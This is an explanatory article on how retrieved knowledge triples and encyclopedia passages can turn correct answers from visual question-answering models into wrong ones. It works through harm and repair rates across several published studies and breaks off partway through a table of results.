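# When retrieved knowledge makes visual question-answering models wrong

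## What does it mean to give a visual question-answering model outside knowledge?

Visual question answering is the task of answering a written question about an image. Some questions, such as how many giraffes are in a photograph, can be answered from the image alone, but others require facts that no photograph can show, such as the year a church was built. For these questions, engineers often give the model outside knowledge. A program looks up facts in a database or an encyclopedia and adds them to the model's input, along with the image and the question. This improves the answers on average, but it makes some of them worse, including answers that the model got right from the image alone.

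### What the model receives and returns

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists its usual parts as a vision tower, a projection layer and a large language model. The vision tower converts the image into lists of numbers, and the projection layer converts those into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then produces an answer from the image and text together, one word or part of a word at a time. Retrieved facts normally enter the text input as extra phrases or sentences near the question.

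Even without those facts, a model has general knowledge stored in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A current model can explain what an umbrella is for without a database. "Outside" knowledge therefore means knowledge from outside the image, and it is often already in the model's parameters.

### Facts as triples

A scene graph describes what is visible in one image as a set of triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. For a photograph of a man holding an umbrella, with a bicycle to the left of him in the picture, it would contain (man, holds, umbrella) and (bicycle, left of, man). A knowledge triple has the same three parts but represents a general fact about the world, such as (umbrella, used for, keeping off rain).

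A knowledge graph is a large collection of such triples, linked by the things they share. *FVQA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2016) combined three public knowledge graphs. DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia, supplied categories, such as (Wii, category, video game console). ConceptNet supplied common sense, such as that a lighthouse is used to signal danger, and WebChild supplied comparisons, such as that a giraffe is taller than a rhino. One of the paper's questions is what the red object on the ground in a photograph can be used for. To answer, a system has to recognize a fire hydrant in the image and then find in the graph that hydrants are used for fighting fires.

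Cao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Routed Visual Question Reasoning*, joined the two kinds of graph by matching object names in the scene graphs of 32,910 photographs to a knowledge base of 193,449 facts. An umbrella in a picture and the umbrella in the knowledge base became one node. A program then picked one triple, or two that shared a node, and filled in a template to make a question. In the paper's example, (man, holds, umbrella) leads to (umbrella, used for, keep out rain).

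The notation doesn't distinguish the two kinds of triple once they are placed together. For example, ConceptNet contains (tap, at location, bathroom), which is a reasonable generalization about taps but no evidence of where the tap in a particular photograph is.

### Four questions about one picture

| Question | Answer | Triples that lead to it | Hops | Needs an outside fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
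| What is the man holding? | an umbrella | (man, holds, umbrella) | 1 | no |
| What is left of the man? | a bicycle | (bicycle, left of, man) | 1 | no |
| What is an umbrella used for? | keeping off rain | (umbrella, used for, keeping off rain) | 1 | yes |
| What is the thing the man is holding used for? | keeping off rain | (man, holds, umbrella), then (umbrella, used for, keeping off rain) | 2 | yes |

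A hop is one link between two things that a system has to follow to reach the answer. The link may be in the image or in the knowledge graph, so a one-hop question can still require outside knowledge. "What is the man holding?" and "What is an umbrella used for?" both take one hop, but only the first can be answered from the picture. Cao and colleagues give a less obvious example, which asks for the object in a kitchen photograph that belongs to the category of machines. The answer, the toaster, is clearly visible, but the single triple needed to identify it as a machine, (toaster, belongs to, machine), comes from the knowledge base.

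A question can also take two steps without needing outside knowledge. Answering "What is next to the person with the umbrella?" means going from the umbrella to the man and then from the man to the bicycle, and both steps are visible in the image. Of the 157,201 questions that Cao and colleagues generated, 88,753 take two steps and 87,193 depend on the knowledge base, but the two groups only partly overlap.

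Researchers also count hops in different ways, which makes results hard to compare across papers. *Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset in which a single-hop question has its answer in the Wikipedia article about the thing in the picture, for example "Who founded this monastery?" Every such question needs an outside source, and recognizing the monastery does not count as a hop. *ReasonVQA* (2025) also starts counting after recognition, at the object's entry in the knowledge graph, and follows at most three triples. *M³-VQA* (2026) counts hops as the number of Wikipedia pages the answer requires, so "What is the man holding?" would have none.

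### How the facts reach the model

A retrieval system finds the things the image and question are about, fetches facts that mention them, ranks those facts, and adds the top ones to the model's input. *Precision Empowers, Excess Distracts* (Jhalani, K M and Bhattacharyya, 2024) describes such a system in enough detail to trace the umbrella picture through it.

Retrieval starts with the objects in the image. Two of the three datasets the researchers used come with labels for these objects, such as "man", "umbrella" and "bicycle". The third has no labels, so they cut each of its images into four patches and used CLIP to compare every patch with the triples. CLIP is a model that represents images and text in a common numerical space, where a picture and a fitting phrase lie close together. The researchers used patches because a comparison with the whole image can miss small objects, such as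 a flower vase.

The system then fetches every triple that has one of these objects as its subject or its object. For the umbrella picture, these might include (umbrella, used for, keeping off rain), (bicycle, has, two wheels), (bicycle, slower than, car) and (man, is a, human). When the researchers added ConceptNet triples for the objects in one dataset's images, the store grew from about 3,400 triples to 99,586.

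To cut this down, the system ranks the triples. It turns the question and each triple into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and scores each triple by how similar its vector is to the question's. Before scoring, Jhalani and colleagues replace all names with a blank so that the match depends on the relation. Otherwise, the question "Who is to the right of R. Madhavan?" would bring up the triple that names the actor's wife, only because both contain his name. They tried two cutoffs, keeping either the five best triples or every triple that scores 0.8 or more.

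The choice between keeping a fixed number of triples and using a threshold matters for "What is left of the man?" No knowledge graph records where this particular bicycle stands, so the model should get no triples. A rule that always keeps five will still add five, while a threshold can add none, though it won't always. Jhalani and colleagues make the same point about the question on R. Madhavan, which the image alone answers. They describe extra triples as noise that often confuses the model.

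The selected triples are written as a line of text, separated by markers, and added to the input with the question.

Finding the right fact is hard. Cao and colleagues tried a simpler search, which matched the nouns in the question against the knowledge base and passed on sixteen triples. Their model, which received the facts as vectors instead of text, scored 20.52% without these triples, 21.30% with them, and 42.08% when the researchers supplied the correct triple themselves. They concluded that the search had found the supporting fact for only a small fraction of the questions. One possible reason is that a question may not name the object it asks about. In the umbrella example, the question "What is the thing the man is holding used for?" does not contain the word "umbrella", so a search on its nouns will turn up facts about men.

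When the source is an encyclopedia, the steps are much the same, except that the system works with passages of text. Mensink and colleagues sent each image to Google Lens, a visual search service, to identify the building or species, fetched the matching Wikipedia article, and had a language model pick out the sections that seemed to contain the answer. Lens led to the right article for 47.4% of the questions. A mistake at this stage carries through to the end, so if Lens confuses two churches, the model receives an accurate founding date for the wrong church.

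### Why retrieve at all

Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019), in *OK-VQA*, built a dataset of 14,055 questions that cannot be answered from the image alone, to test whether systems could find and use outside knowledge. A typical question asks which American president is associated with the stuffed bear in the image. But much of the knowledge these questions require is common, and larger models came to store it in their parameters. By 2023, Google's vision-language model PaLI scored 64.5% on OK-VQA without retrieval, while REVEAL, which uses retrieval, scored 59.1%. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*, asked people 500 of the questions and found that 70.8% did not require a search engine.

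Two harder datasets followed. Encyclopedic-VQA tests knowledge of detailed properties of particular species and landmarks, and identifies the Wikipedia section that supports each answer. InfoSeek, built by Chen and colleagues, contains questions that a person might want to look up about something in a picture and that common sense can't answer. On Encyclopedic-VQA's single-hop questions, PaLI scored 13.0% without retrieval, 28.1% with sections found by the Lens system, and 48.8% with the correct section. Mensink and colleagues report larger gains for the language model PaLM, from 19.7% without retrieval to 48.8% with automatic retrieval and 87.0% with the correct section. However, PaLM cannot process images, so retrieval also made up for its inability to see the picture.

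Recent papers still report gains from retrieval. *CLIMB* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists LLaVA-v1.5, an open vision-language model, at 16.9% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 7.8% on InfoSeek without retrieval. The paper's retrieval system, built on the same language model, scores 34.8% and 39.1%. Xu and colleagues reach 54.7% and 50.8% by adding a better retriever to an existing system. Newer models score higher without retrieval. *Enhancing Visual Question Answering with Multimodal LLMs via Chain-of-Question Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 20.3% and 23.2%, which is still less than half of what the best of these retrieval systems achieve.

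Systems with a knowledge base do not always outscore those without one, even on questions designed for retrieval. On the human-written part of InfoSeek, the best system with a knowledge base scored 18.2% and the best without one scored 10.8%. On the larger part, which Chen and colleagues generated semi-automatically from a knowledge graph, the best system with a knowledge base scored 20.1% and the best without one scored 22.1%. The models without a knowledge base did better on coarse questions, such as which continent a building is on, where the appearance of the place may be enough to suggest the answer.

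### The same question with and without facts

None of these averages reveals what happened to any single question. For that, the same model has to answer the same question twice. In the no-knowledge run, which papers also call closed-book, it answers from the image and the question alone. In the with-knowledge run it receives the retrieved facts as well. Here is how the two runs might go for the umbrella picture, in an invented example that follows the wording of the prompts that Jhalani and colleagues published:

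| | No-knowledge run | With-knowledge run |
|---|---|---|
| Image | man, umbrella, bicycle | the same |
| Instruction | answer in one or two words | the same, plus a note that triples follow "for your assistance" |
| Question | What is left of the man? | the same |
| Added facts | none | (umbrella, used for, keeping off rain); (man, is a, human); (umbrella, related to, rain) |
| Answer | bicycle | umbrella |

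This example is a harmful flip, which is a question that the model answers correctly in the no-knowledge run and wrongly in the with-knowledge run. All the added triples are true but irrelevant to the question, and two of them mention an object that is in the picture and could be mistaken for an answer.

The definition requires that the model stay the same and only the facts change, but published comparisons often don't meet this requirement. InfoSeek's "No KB" and "With KB" settings resemble the two runs, but their best scores come from different models, so we can't tell whether the facts explain why one model gets a question right and the other gets it wrong. The prompts of Jhalani and colleagues come closer, but both include the names of the people or objects in the image, so even the run without triples includes some added information. Their exact-match test also produced scoring errors.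 Of 200 answers it had marked wrong, 18 were faults of the test, including one where the model gave a name and the expected answer was "Person in the left".

Even a clean comparison can hide flips if the researchers publish only the totals. On KVQA, a dataset of questions about well-known people, LLaVA-v1.6 scored 55.2% without triples and 64.5% with them, a gain of 9.3 points. The triples may have corrected 9.3 answers in every hundred and spoiled none, or they may equally have corrected 19.3 and spoiled ten, since both would give the same totals.

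## How often do added facts turn right answers into wrong ones?

To measure how often added facts turn right answers wrong, researchers have to compare a model's answers to each question with and without those facts. Two groups did this in 2026. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When RAG Hurts*, tested general-purpose models on OK-VQA, Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding retrieved text to a model's input.) Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, tested models on chest X-rays, photographs of people and satellite images, and named the effect "recorruption". Both groups found that right answers turned wrong even when the added text included accurate, relevant information. Jung and Wang's figures give an exact harm rate in four cases, ranging from 2.64% to 24.75%.

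### Four groups of questions

An answer can be right or wrong in each run, which sorts the questions into four groups. Here they are for an invented set of 100 questions:

| | Right with facts | Wrong with facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without facts** | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| **Wrong without facts** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The model gets 60 of the 100 questions right in the no-knowledge run, so its accuracy without knowledge, a, is 0.60. Six of those 60 answers become wrong with the added facts, so the harm rate h is 0.10. Ten of the 40 originally wrong answers become right, so the repair rate r is 0.25.

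The right answers in the with-knowledge run come from two groups. As a share of all questions, the model keeps a(1 − h) of its original right answers, and the repairs add (1 − a)r. Accuracy with facts is therefore a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r, and subtracting a leaves the change:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − a·h

In the example, the change in accuracy is 0.40 × 0.25 − 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. The added facts raise accuracy by 4 points overall, but they also turn six right answers into wrong ones in every hundred questions.

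By the same formula, facts that help a weak model can hurt a strong one. If r and h stay the same but the model starts at 90% accuracy, it gains 2.5 correct answers per hundred questions and loses 9, so its accuracy falls by 6.5 points. Added facts lower accuracy when the model's starting accuracy a is above r/(r + h), or about 71% here. In practice r and h will also differ between models, but a model with few wrong answers has little to gain whatever its repair rate.

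Percentages of flips are easy to misread because they depend on the denominator. The six flips above are 6% of all the questions and 10% of the answers that started out right. The difference can be much larger. *RAGFlip* (2026), a study of text-only questions, examines what happens when engineers replace one search program with another. On 143 questions where a newer program retrieved worse passages than the old one, 24 answers, or 16.8%, went from right to wrong. The model had already answered the other 119 wrongly with the old passages, so those 24 flips were 100% of the answers that started out right.

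### Harm rates in four models

Jung and Wang report a "correction rate" and a "degradation rate", which are the same as r and h on tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. Two of their three tasks are of this kind.

The first uses photographs of people, each labelled with a profession and a gender. Two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL-7B, wrote a short story about each person's working day. In the run with added knowledge, the models also received a gender-neutral Wikipedia introduction to the profession. A story counted as right if its pronouns matched the labelled gender.

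In the second task, SkySenseGPT-7B and EarthDial, which are built for satellite images, chose which of 45 types of land or structure a picture showed. The added text contained the Wikipedia paragraph for the correct type and four paragraphs about other types that a search program had selected.

The last four rows of this table follow from Jung and Wang's scores and rates, and give the size of each group per hundred questions:

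| | Qwen2.5-VL, people | DeepSeek-VL-7B, people | SkySenseGPT-7B, satellite | EarthDial, satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without facts | 84.91% | 90.24% | 68.90% | 93.13% |
| Accuracy with facts | 84.34% | 90.89% | 65.74% | 91.28% |
| Harm rate (h) | 5.41% | 2.64% | 24.75% | 6.47% |
| Repair rate (r) | 26.62% | 31.05% | 44.68% | 60.82% |
| Right, stays right | 80.3 | 87.9 | 51.8 | 87.1 |
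| Right, turns wrong | 4.6 | 2.4 | 17.1 | 6.0 |
| Wrong, turns right | 4.0 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 4.2 |
| Wrong, stays wrong | 11.1 | 6.7 | 17.2 | 2.7 |

(The paper labels the Qwen model as the 7-billion-parameter version in some places and the 3-billion one in others.)

The formula reproduces the reported change in accuracy to within about 0.01 points in all four columns. The changes are modest, and the largest is a fall of 3.16 points for SkySenseGPT. Yet 31% of that model's answers switched between right and wrong. A quarter of its right answers became wrong even though it was given the paragraph on the correct type.

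The added text lowered EarthDial's accuracy by 1.85 points, even though it corrected 61% of the model's wrong answers and spoiled only 6.5% of its right ones. The model was already right 93% of the time, so the 6.5% applied to 93 of every 100 answers and the 61% to only seven.

### What averages reveal about flips

Zhao and colleagues tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and two of Qwen2.5-VL. To keep retrieval errors out of the results, they mostly supplied oracle context, which is text chosen because it is relevant or contains the answer. The scores below are percentages, first without that text and then with it.

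| Model | OK-VQA | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.65 → 65.46 | 17.57 → 53.89 | 8.01 → 44.01 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 64.32 → 66.76 | 18.80 → 61.23 | 8.14 → 46.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.97 → 62.24 | 22.93 → 75.63 | 17.88 → 51.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.92 → 63.80 | 25.15 → 82.21 | 19.58 → 45.71 |

Every model gained on every dataset. Zhao and colleagues sorted the questions into the four groups and describe the answers that turned from right to wrong as "a non-trivial subset". They chart the group sizes but do not state a harm rate in the text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, their remedy, a change to the model's attention, corrected 74.68% of these harmful flips on OK-VQA, 70.18% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 44.44% on InfoSeek. These percentages do not show how many flips there were.

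The averages do limit what the harm rate can be. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 3.81 points on OK-VQA, so repairs outnumbered flips by about four per hundred questions. With the text, it still got 34.54% of the questions wrong. Its harm rate could be anywhere from zero, if it also got all of those questions wrong in the no-knowledge run, to 56%, if it got them all right.

On the other two datasets, the model had few right answers before the text was added, so the text could have turned at most 17.57 answers per hundred questions wrong on Encyclopedic-VQA and 8.01 on InfoSeek. Since the model gained 36 points on both, the text must have corrected at least 44% of its wrong answers on Encyclopedic-VQA and 39% on InfoSeek.

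OK-VQA therefore has the most right answers that could flip to wrong, but its oracle context is the least reliable. A passage qualifies if it contains the words of the expected answer. For example, one question shows a game and asks what it is called when the player misses the ball. The answer is "strike", so a passage about a labor strike could qualify. When a right answer turns wrong on OK-VQA, the text may therefore have been irrelevant. Encyclopedic-VQA pairs each question with the passage from which it was written, and on InfoSeek people verified the link between question and passage. Better evidence that accurate, relevant text causes flips has to come from these two datasets, where LLaVA-1.5-7B had only about 660 and 380 right answers before the text was added.

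Ordinary retrieval helped much less than oracle context. When Zhao and colleagues used CLIP to find passages for InfoSeek, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 24.21% with the best passage, 15.68% with the best three and 9.86% with the best five. The last score is less than two points above the model's score with no passages.

### Partial credit and wrong reference answers

The four groups work only for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. Jung and Wang's third task, describing the main findings in a chest X-ray, gave partial credit for partly correct descriptions. The medical models MedGemma-4B and CheXagent-8B received five radiology reports as context, and the middle one was the actual report for that X-ray. A program extracted the diagnoses from the model's description and compared them with those in the actual report.

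MedGemma's average rose from 63.76% to 66.33%, with a correction rate of 28.00% and a degradation rate of 13.56%. CheXagent's average fell from 65.51% to 64.56%, with a correction rate of 15.88% and a degradation rate of 10.36%. If these rates were r and h, the formula would give a rise of 1.5 points for MedGemma and a fall of 1.3 points for CheXagent. The actual changes were a rise of 2.57 points and a fall of 0.95 points.

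The mismatch arises because a description that scores 0.5 can get better or worse. Jung and Wang mention a cutoff between success and failure in their main text, but in their appendix formulas they add up fractions of a point. They divide the points gained by the number of descriptions that started below a perfect score, and the points lost by the number that started above zero, so a half-right description is included in both counts.

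We can still estimate the damage. No description can score more than 1, so MedGemma's average of 63.76% means that between 63.76% and 100% of its descriptions started above zero. Multiplying that range by the degradation rate gives a loss of 8.6 to 13.6 points per hundred X-rays. For CheXagent, the loss is 6.8 to 10.4 points. These figures measure lost credit, so many small losses could produce the same total as a few descriptions that went completely wrong.

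OK-VQA's usual scoring also gives partial credit, depending on how many human annotators gave the same answer. Anyone who sorts its questions into four groups has to choose a score cutoff, which affects the counts.

Errors in the reference answers can also create false flips. If the reference is wrong and the model's first answer matches it, an accurate fact that corrects the model will count as harm. Scoring faults like those Jhalani and colleagues found can cause the same problem when the model rephrases a right answer after reading the added text. If two of the six flips in the invented example were false, the true harm rate would be 6.7% instead of 10%.

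### Would the answers have changed anyway?

Adding facts also makes the prompt longer and often changes the instructions. For Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek, Zhao and colleagues told the model to answer "based on the image" in the run without added knowledge. In the run with added knowledge, they also told it that it had been given context and should try to answer even if the context didn't help. Jung and Wang were more careful with the X-rays and photographs of people, using the same instruction with and without added facts.

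Even the position of the question affects accuracy. Zhao and colleagues normally put it before the added text. When they put it after the same text on OK-VQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 65.46% to 68.17%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 63.80% to 61.92%, exactly its score without any added text. Effects this large make it hard to attribute a flipped answer to the content of the facts.

A control would help separate the two. Researchers could run the model a third time with neutral text of the same length, such as a passage on an unrelated subject, and count how many right answers turn wrong. Suppose that in the invented example, neutral text turned 5% of the right answers wrong and 7.5% of the wrong answers right. Three answers per hundred questions would change in each direction, so accuracy would stay the same. The facts would then account for only about three of the six harmful flips.

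Neither study includes this control. When Jung and Wang repeated their evaluations, the harm rates in the table above had standard deviations below one point. The flips are therefore unlikely to be accidents of a single run, but the repeats used the same design, so they cannot separate the effect of the facts from the effect of a longer prompt.

The task with photographs of people comes closest to a test with neutral text. The Wikipedia introduction was gender-neutral and the question already named the profession, so the text contained nothing that could reveal the right pronoun. Yet adding it corrected 26.62% of Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers and 31.05% of DeepSeek-VL's, so something other than knowledge must have caused those corrections. The models' answers for some pictures may have been so unstable that almost any change to the prompt could flip them. Jung and Wang explain the changes from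 right to wrong differently, arguing that the text leads the model to rely on stereotypes about the profession instead of the picture. Both effects may be present, and testing a neutral passage on an unrelated subject would show how much each contributes.

*RAGFlip* gives a rough background rate for answer changes, although only for text questions. On questions where a newer search program had retrieved worse passages, 15.2% to 21.2% of answers got worse, but so did 1.3% to 7.2% in control samples of the same size. The lowest harm rates in Jung and Wang's table, 2.64% and 5.41%, fall within the control range, while SkySenseGPT's 24.75% is well above it.

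Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, controlled the wording more tightly. They gave four open models a document that stated the right answer, then changed only that answer to a wrong one, such as a different animal or color. The models replaced between 34.8% and 71.4% of their right answers with the false one. The two documents had almost the same text, so a longer prompt cannot explain this. These figures are not harm rates either, because the first run already included a correct document, and some of the answers the models abandoned may have come from it rather than from the image.

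### Newer and larger models

The paired studies mostly tested small open models. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30,000 questions that combine images with outside knowledge. With a simple search of a Wikipedia-based collection, GPT-5.4's score rose from 37.5% to 47.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 57.1% to 57.4%. When a separate planning model broke the search into steps, GPT-5.4 reached 52.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 61.9%.

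The harm rates can't be worked out from these gains. A fall in accuracy, however, sets a minimum. If accuracy drops by five points, at least five answers in every hundred must have gone from right to wrong. Ma and colleagues report some falls on the third of their questions that ask about details visible only in another picture of the person or thing shown. When they gave each model the correct names of what was in the image, accuracy on these questions fell from 58.0% to 56.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 51.0% to 45.7% for the smaller MiniCPM-V 4.5. MiniCPM therefore lost at least 5.3 of its original 51.0 points, a harm rate of at least 10%.

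The largest drop came when a model could search the web for text but not images. Qwen3.6-27B answered 53.2% of these questions correctly with no outside knowledge, 30.8% with text search alone, and 62.2% with both text and image search. With text search alone, at least 22 of every 100 answers turned from right to wrong, or at least 42% of those that were originally right. The web runs also put the model inside a program that plans and carries out searches, so the added facts may not account for the whole drop.

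Studies of search agents do not show how often added facts turn commercial models' right answers into wrong ones either. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents using Claude, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o failed mainly after retrieval, often because they did not reliably use the evidence they had found. Such a failure is a harmful flip only if the model would have answered correctly without searching. There are no known question-by-question counts of harmful flips for the leading commercial models of 2026, although some may exist.

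## Which questions lose accuracy when knowledge triples are added?

The evidence is mixed on whether adding knowledge triples lowers accuracy on questions that the image alone answers. These questions should be the most likely to lose accuracy, because a fact about umbrellas, for example, can't help a model see what is to the left of a man. Two older studies scored different types of question separately. Jhalani and colleagues gave triples to OFA, a small vision-language model, and found that accuracy fell on questions about people's positions in a picture but rose on most other types. Cao and colleagues, who joined scene graphs to a knowledge base, found almost no loss on questions that need no outside fact. The models in both studies are now far behind the best, but tests from 2025 and 2026 also give mixed results.

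### How the OFA study chose its triples

OFA takes an image, a question, a list of names and a line of triples as one sequence and generates an answer. Jhalani and colleagues used two versions, OFA Base with 182 million parameters and OFA Large with 472 million, about a fifteenth of the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their main dataset comes from *KVQA* (Shah, Mishra and colleagues, 2019) and contains 183,000 questions about 24,000 photographs of well-known people. Its facts come from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. The other two datasets, CRIC-VQA with 494,000 questions and FVQA with 5,826, cover common sense about everyday things. KVQA is the only dataset for which the paper gives OFA's scores without triples and breaks the results down by category.

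The filter gives OFA every triple that reaches the similarity threshold of 0.8, without a separate step to predict how many facts a question needs. The researchers chose this threshold by observation because it let through nearly all the relevant triples.

The outcome also depends on which triples the filter can choose from. A one-hop search collects triples that mention a person in the picture, and a two-hop search adds triples about the things those triples mention. For example, one KVQA question asks who founded the political party of the person second from the left. That person is Narendra Modi, and a one-hop search finds (Narendra Modi, member of, BJP). Only a two-hop search also finds (BJP, founded by, Syama Prasad Mookerjee), which contains the answer.

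These are the scores on KVQA:

| Triples added | OFA Base | OFA Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.70% | 76.70% |
| All triples about the people in the image | 72.00% | 73.67% |
| Five most similar, one-hop | 82.45% | 83.20% |
| All with similarity of 0.8 or more, one-hop | 83.65% | 85.35% |
| Five most similar, two-hop | 83.57% | 82.70% |
| All with similarity of 0.8 or more, two-hop | 85.15% | 87.55% |

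Adding every triple about the people in the image raised OFA Base's accuracy by 9.30 points but lowered OFA Large's by 3.03. OFA Large started with more right answers, so the triples could make more of its answers wrong and correct fewer. Its lead over OFA Base shrank from 14 points to less than two.

Filtered triples helped both models, and the variable number beat the fixed five in every comparison. The gap was widest for OFA Large with two-hop triples, at 4.85 points. On CRIC-VQA the variable number did better by 5.68 points for OFA Base and 6.52 for OFA Large. The researchers also fine-tuned LLaVA, a much larger model, on KVQA. It scored 72.4% with names alone, 88.1% with five triples and 92.6% with a variable number. (The paper's conclusion gives the advantage over a fixed number as 20%, but that is the gain over no triples. The gain over five triples is 4.5 points.)

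Too few triples may be as harmful as too many. When the number of triples was fixed, accuracy on KVQA was 68.95% with one, 73.42% with three, 82.7% with five, 82.6% with seven and 80.2% with nine. The paper does not say which version of OFA produced these scores, but the figure for five matches OFA Large with two-hop triples. If the other scores come from the same model, accuracy was lower with one or three triples than with none (76.70%). A single triple will often leave out the fact needed to answer the question, and the model may then answer from whatever fact it was given.

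### What the category labels mean

KVQA labels each question by the difficulties it poses, and a question can have several labels. "Do all the people in the image have a common occupation?" is labeled one-hop, multi-entity, intersection and Boolean (yes-or-no). To answer it, a system has to name each person, look up each occupation and compare them.

A "one-hop" question here therefore involves one link in the knowledge graph, starting from a person the system has already identified, unlike a question such as "What is the man holding?" Another one-hop question is how many people in the image were born in the United Kingdom, which a photograph can't show. Multi-hop questions, such as the one about the founder of Modi's party, require at least two links.

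The label "spatial" comes closest to describing questions that the image answers, but it doesn't fit exactly. Shah and colleagues give the example "Who is to the left of Hillary Clinton?" The answer, Aamir Khan, requires knowing both people's names but no facts about their lives. The question about Modi's party is also labelled spatial because it identifies him by his position.

Jhalani and colleagues seem to use "spatial" even more broadly, for questions whose answer is a position. They call "Who among the people in the image lived longest?" a spatial question because the expected answer is "Person in the left", although finding that answer requires birth and death dates. They give the same label to a question about which of the people was ever married to Vladimir Soshalsky.

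OFA can answer some spatial questions without using anyone's position, because it normally receives a list of the people in the image. In the example about R. Madhavan, the list has only two names and the question already contains one of them, so the other must be the answer.

### Results by category

The paper gives scores for each category under three conditions: no triples, all triples about the people in the image, and a variable number of filtered two-hop triples. The table orders the categories by how much adding all the triples changed accuracy.

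| Category | No triples | All triples | Change (points) | Filtered triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 89.02% | 83.43% | −5.59 | 94.50% |
| Intersection | 78.19% | 76.40% | −1.79 | 89.03% |
| One-hop counting | 75.95% | 76.00% | +0.05 | 90.74% |
| Counting | 81.10% | 81.30% | +0.20 | 90.32% |
| One-hop subtraction | 29.80% | 30.06% | +0.26 | 37.89% |
| Subtraction | 4.50% | 7.20% | +2.70 | 40.20% |
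| One-hop | 72.20% | 76.81% | +4.61 | 86.04% |
| Comparison | 83.59% | 88.77% | +5.18 | 90.15% |
| Multi-entity | 71.10% | 76.32% | +5.22 | 88.53% |
| Multi-hop | 74.22% | 81.70% | +7.48 | 90.40% |
| Boolean | 86.10% | 94.40% | +8.30 | 97.17% |
| Multi-relation | 72.12% | 83.92% | +11.80 | 90.77% |

Only spatial and intersection questions lost accuracy. The drop on spatial questions supports the idea that facts do most harm where the model doesn't need them. The drop on intersection questions doesn't support it, because those questions ask what several people have in common and so usually require facts. The unfiltered list probably included the right facts, and OFA failed to pick them out and compare them.

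The researchers conclude that spatial questions don't need triples and that their filter rarely supplies any. Yet accuracy on these questions was 94.50% with the filter, 5.48 points higher than with no triples. If the filter added almost no triples, they can't explain much of that rise. Differences in training may explain some of it. Or the filter may have added triples more often than the researchers suggest, for spatial questions such as the one about Soshalsky's marriage.

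The largest loss in the study may have come from the filter. On multi-hop questions, accuracy was 60.80% with filtered one-hop triples, 13.42 points lower than with no triples and 20.90 lower than with all of them. Two-hop triples raised it to 90.40%. The one-hop list leaves out the second link needed to answer these questions, and every triple on it may look relevant. Jhalani and colleagues blame noise from two-hop triples for their model's weakness on multi-entity questions, where an earlier system scored about 6 points higher. But their results contradict this, since two-hop triples raised accuracy on those questions from 84.01% to 88.53%.

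These averages are also consistent with a wide range of harm rates. If the same model produced both scores for spatial questions, at least 5.59 answers per hundred went from right to wrong. At most 16.57 did, because that is how many were wrong with all the triples. The harm rate was therefore between 6% and 19%. Accuracy rose on one-hop questions, but up to 23.19 answers per hundred could still have turned wrong, so the harm rate could be between zero and 32%. We can't tell from these figures whether spatial questions had the highest harm rate, only that more of their answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

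It is also unclear which version of OFA produced the scores for no triples and all triples, and they don't fit well with either version's totals. With all the triples, OFA Large lost 3.03 points overall, although ten of the twelve categories improved. OFA Base gained 9.30 points overall, although only multi-relation questions gained that much. Both combinations are possible because the categories overlap, but they are surprising.

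### One harmful flip among ten examples

Jhalani and colleagues print ten questions with OFA's answers under no triples, all triples and filtered triples. Only one question, about who is to the right of Jorge Toriello Garrido, went from a correct answer without triples to a wrong one with all triples. OFA correctly answered "Jacobo Árbenz" without triples and with filtered triples, but answered "jajaxedlol" with all triples.

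That string is not a name or a fact about anyone, so OFA did not simply copy a misleading triple. The long list may instead have disrupted its text generation. The paper introduces the problem with a question about R. Madhavan, which would be a more natural case of distraction, but it shows no model answers to that question.

The other nine answers were wrong without triples. Adding all the triples corrected three of them. For example, the answer to a question about a person's country of birth changed from Hungary to Slovakia. The other six stayed wrong, although some of them changed. When asked how long a person lived, OFA answered 72 years without triples, 82 with all of them and 83, the correct number, with filtered triples. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their method, so the proportions don't indicate how often adding triples makes a correct answer wrong.

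### Questions that certainly need no outside fact

KRVQA, a dataset that Cao and colleagues built in 2020, allows a cleaner comparison because it records whether any of a question's triples came from the knowledge base. If none did, the scene graph contains everything needed to answer the question.

A program generated the questions from seven templates. Each template produces a question whose answer is one part of a triple or of a chain of two triples. Types 0 to 2 use one triple, and types 3 to 6 use a chain of two, such as (bicycle, left of, man) and (man, holds, umbrella) in the umbrella picture. For each type, the table shows an example question, reworded to sound natural, and the accuracy of a model called MCAN on questions that need no outside fact. MCAN answered first without triples and then with sixteen retrieved ones.

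| Type | Example | Answer | No triples | 16 triples | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | How is the man related to the umbrella? | holds | 49.60% | 51.32% | +1.72 |
| 1 | What is the man holding? | umbrella | 27.67% | 27.14% | −0.53 |
| 2 | Who is holding the umbrella? | man | 25.76% | 25.69% | −0.07 |
| 3 | The bicycle is left of someone. How is that person related to the umbrella? | holds | 39.69% | 41.23% | +1.54 |
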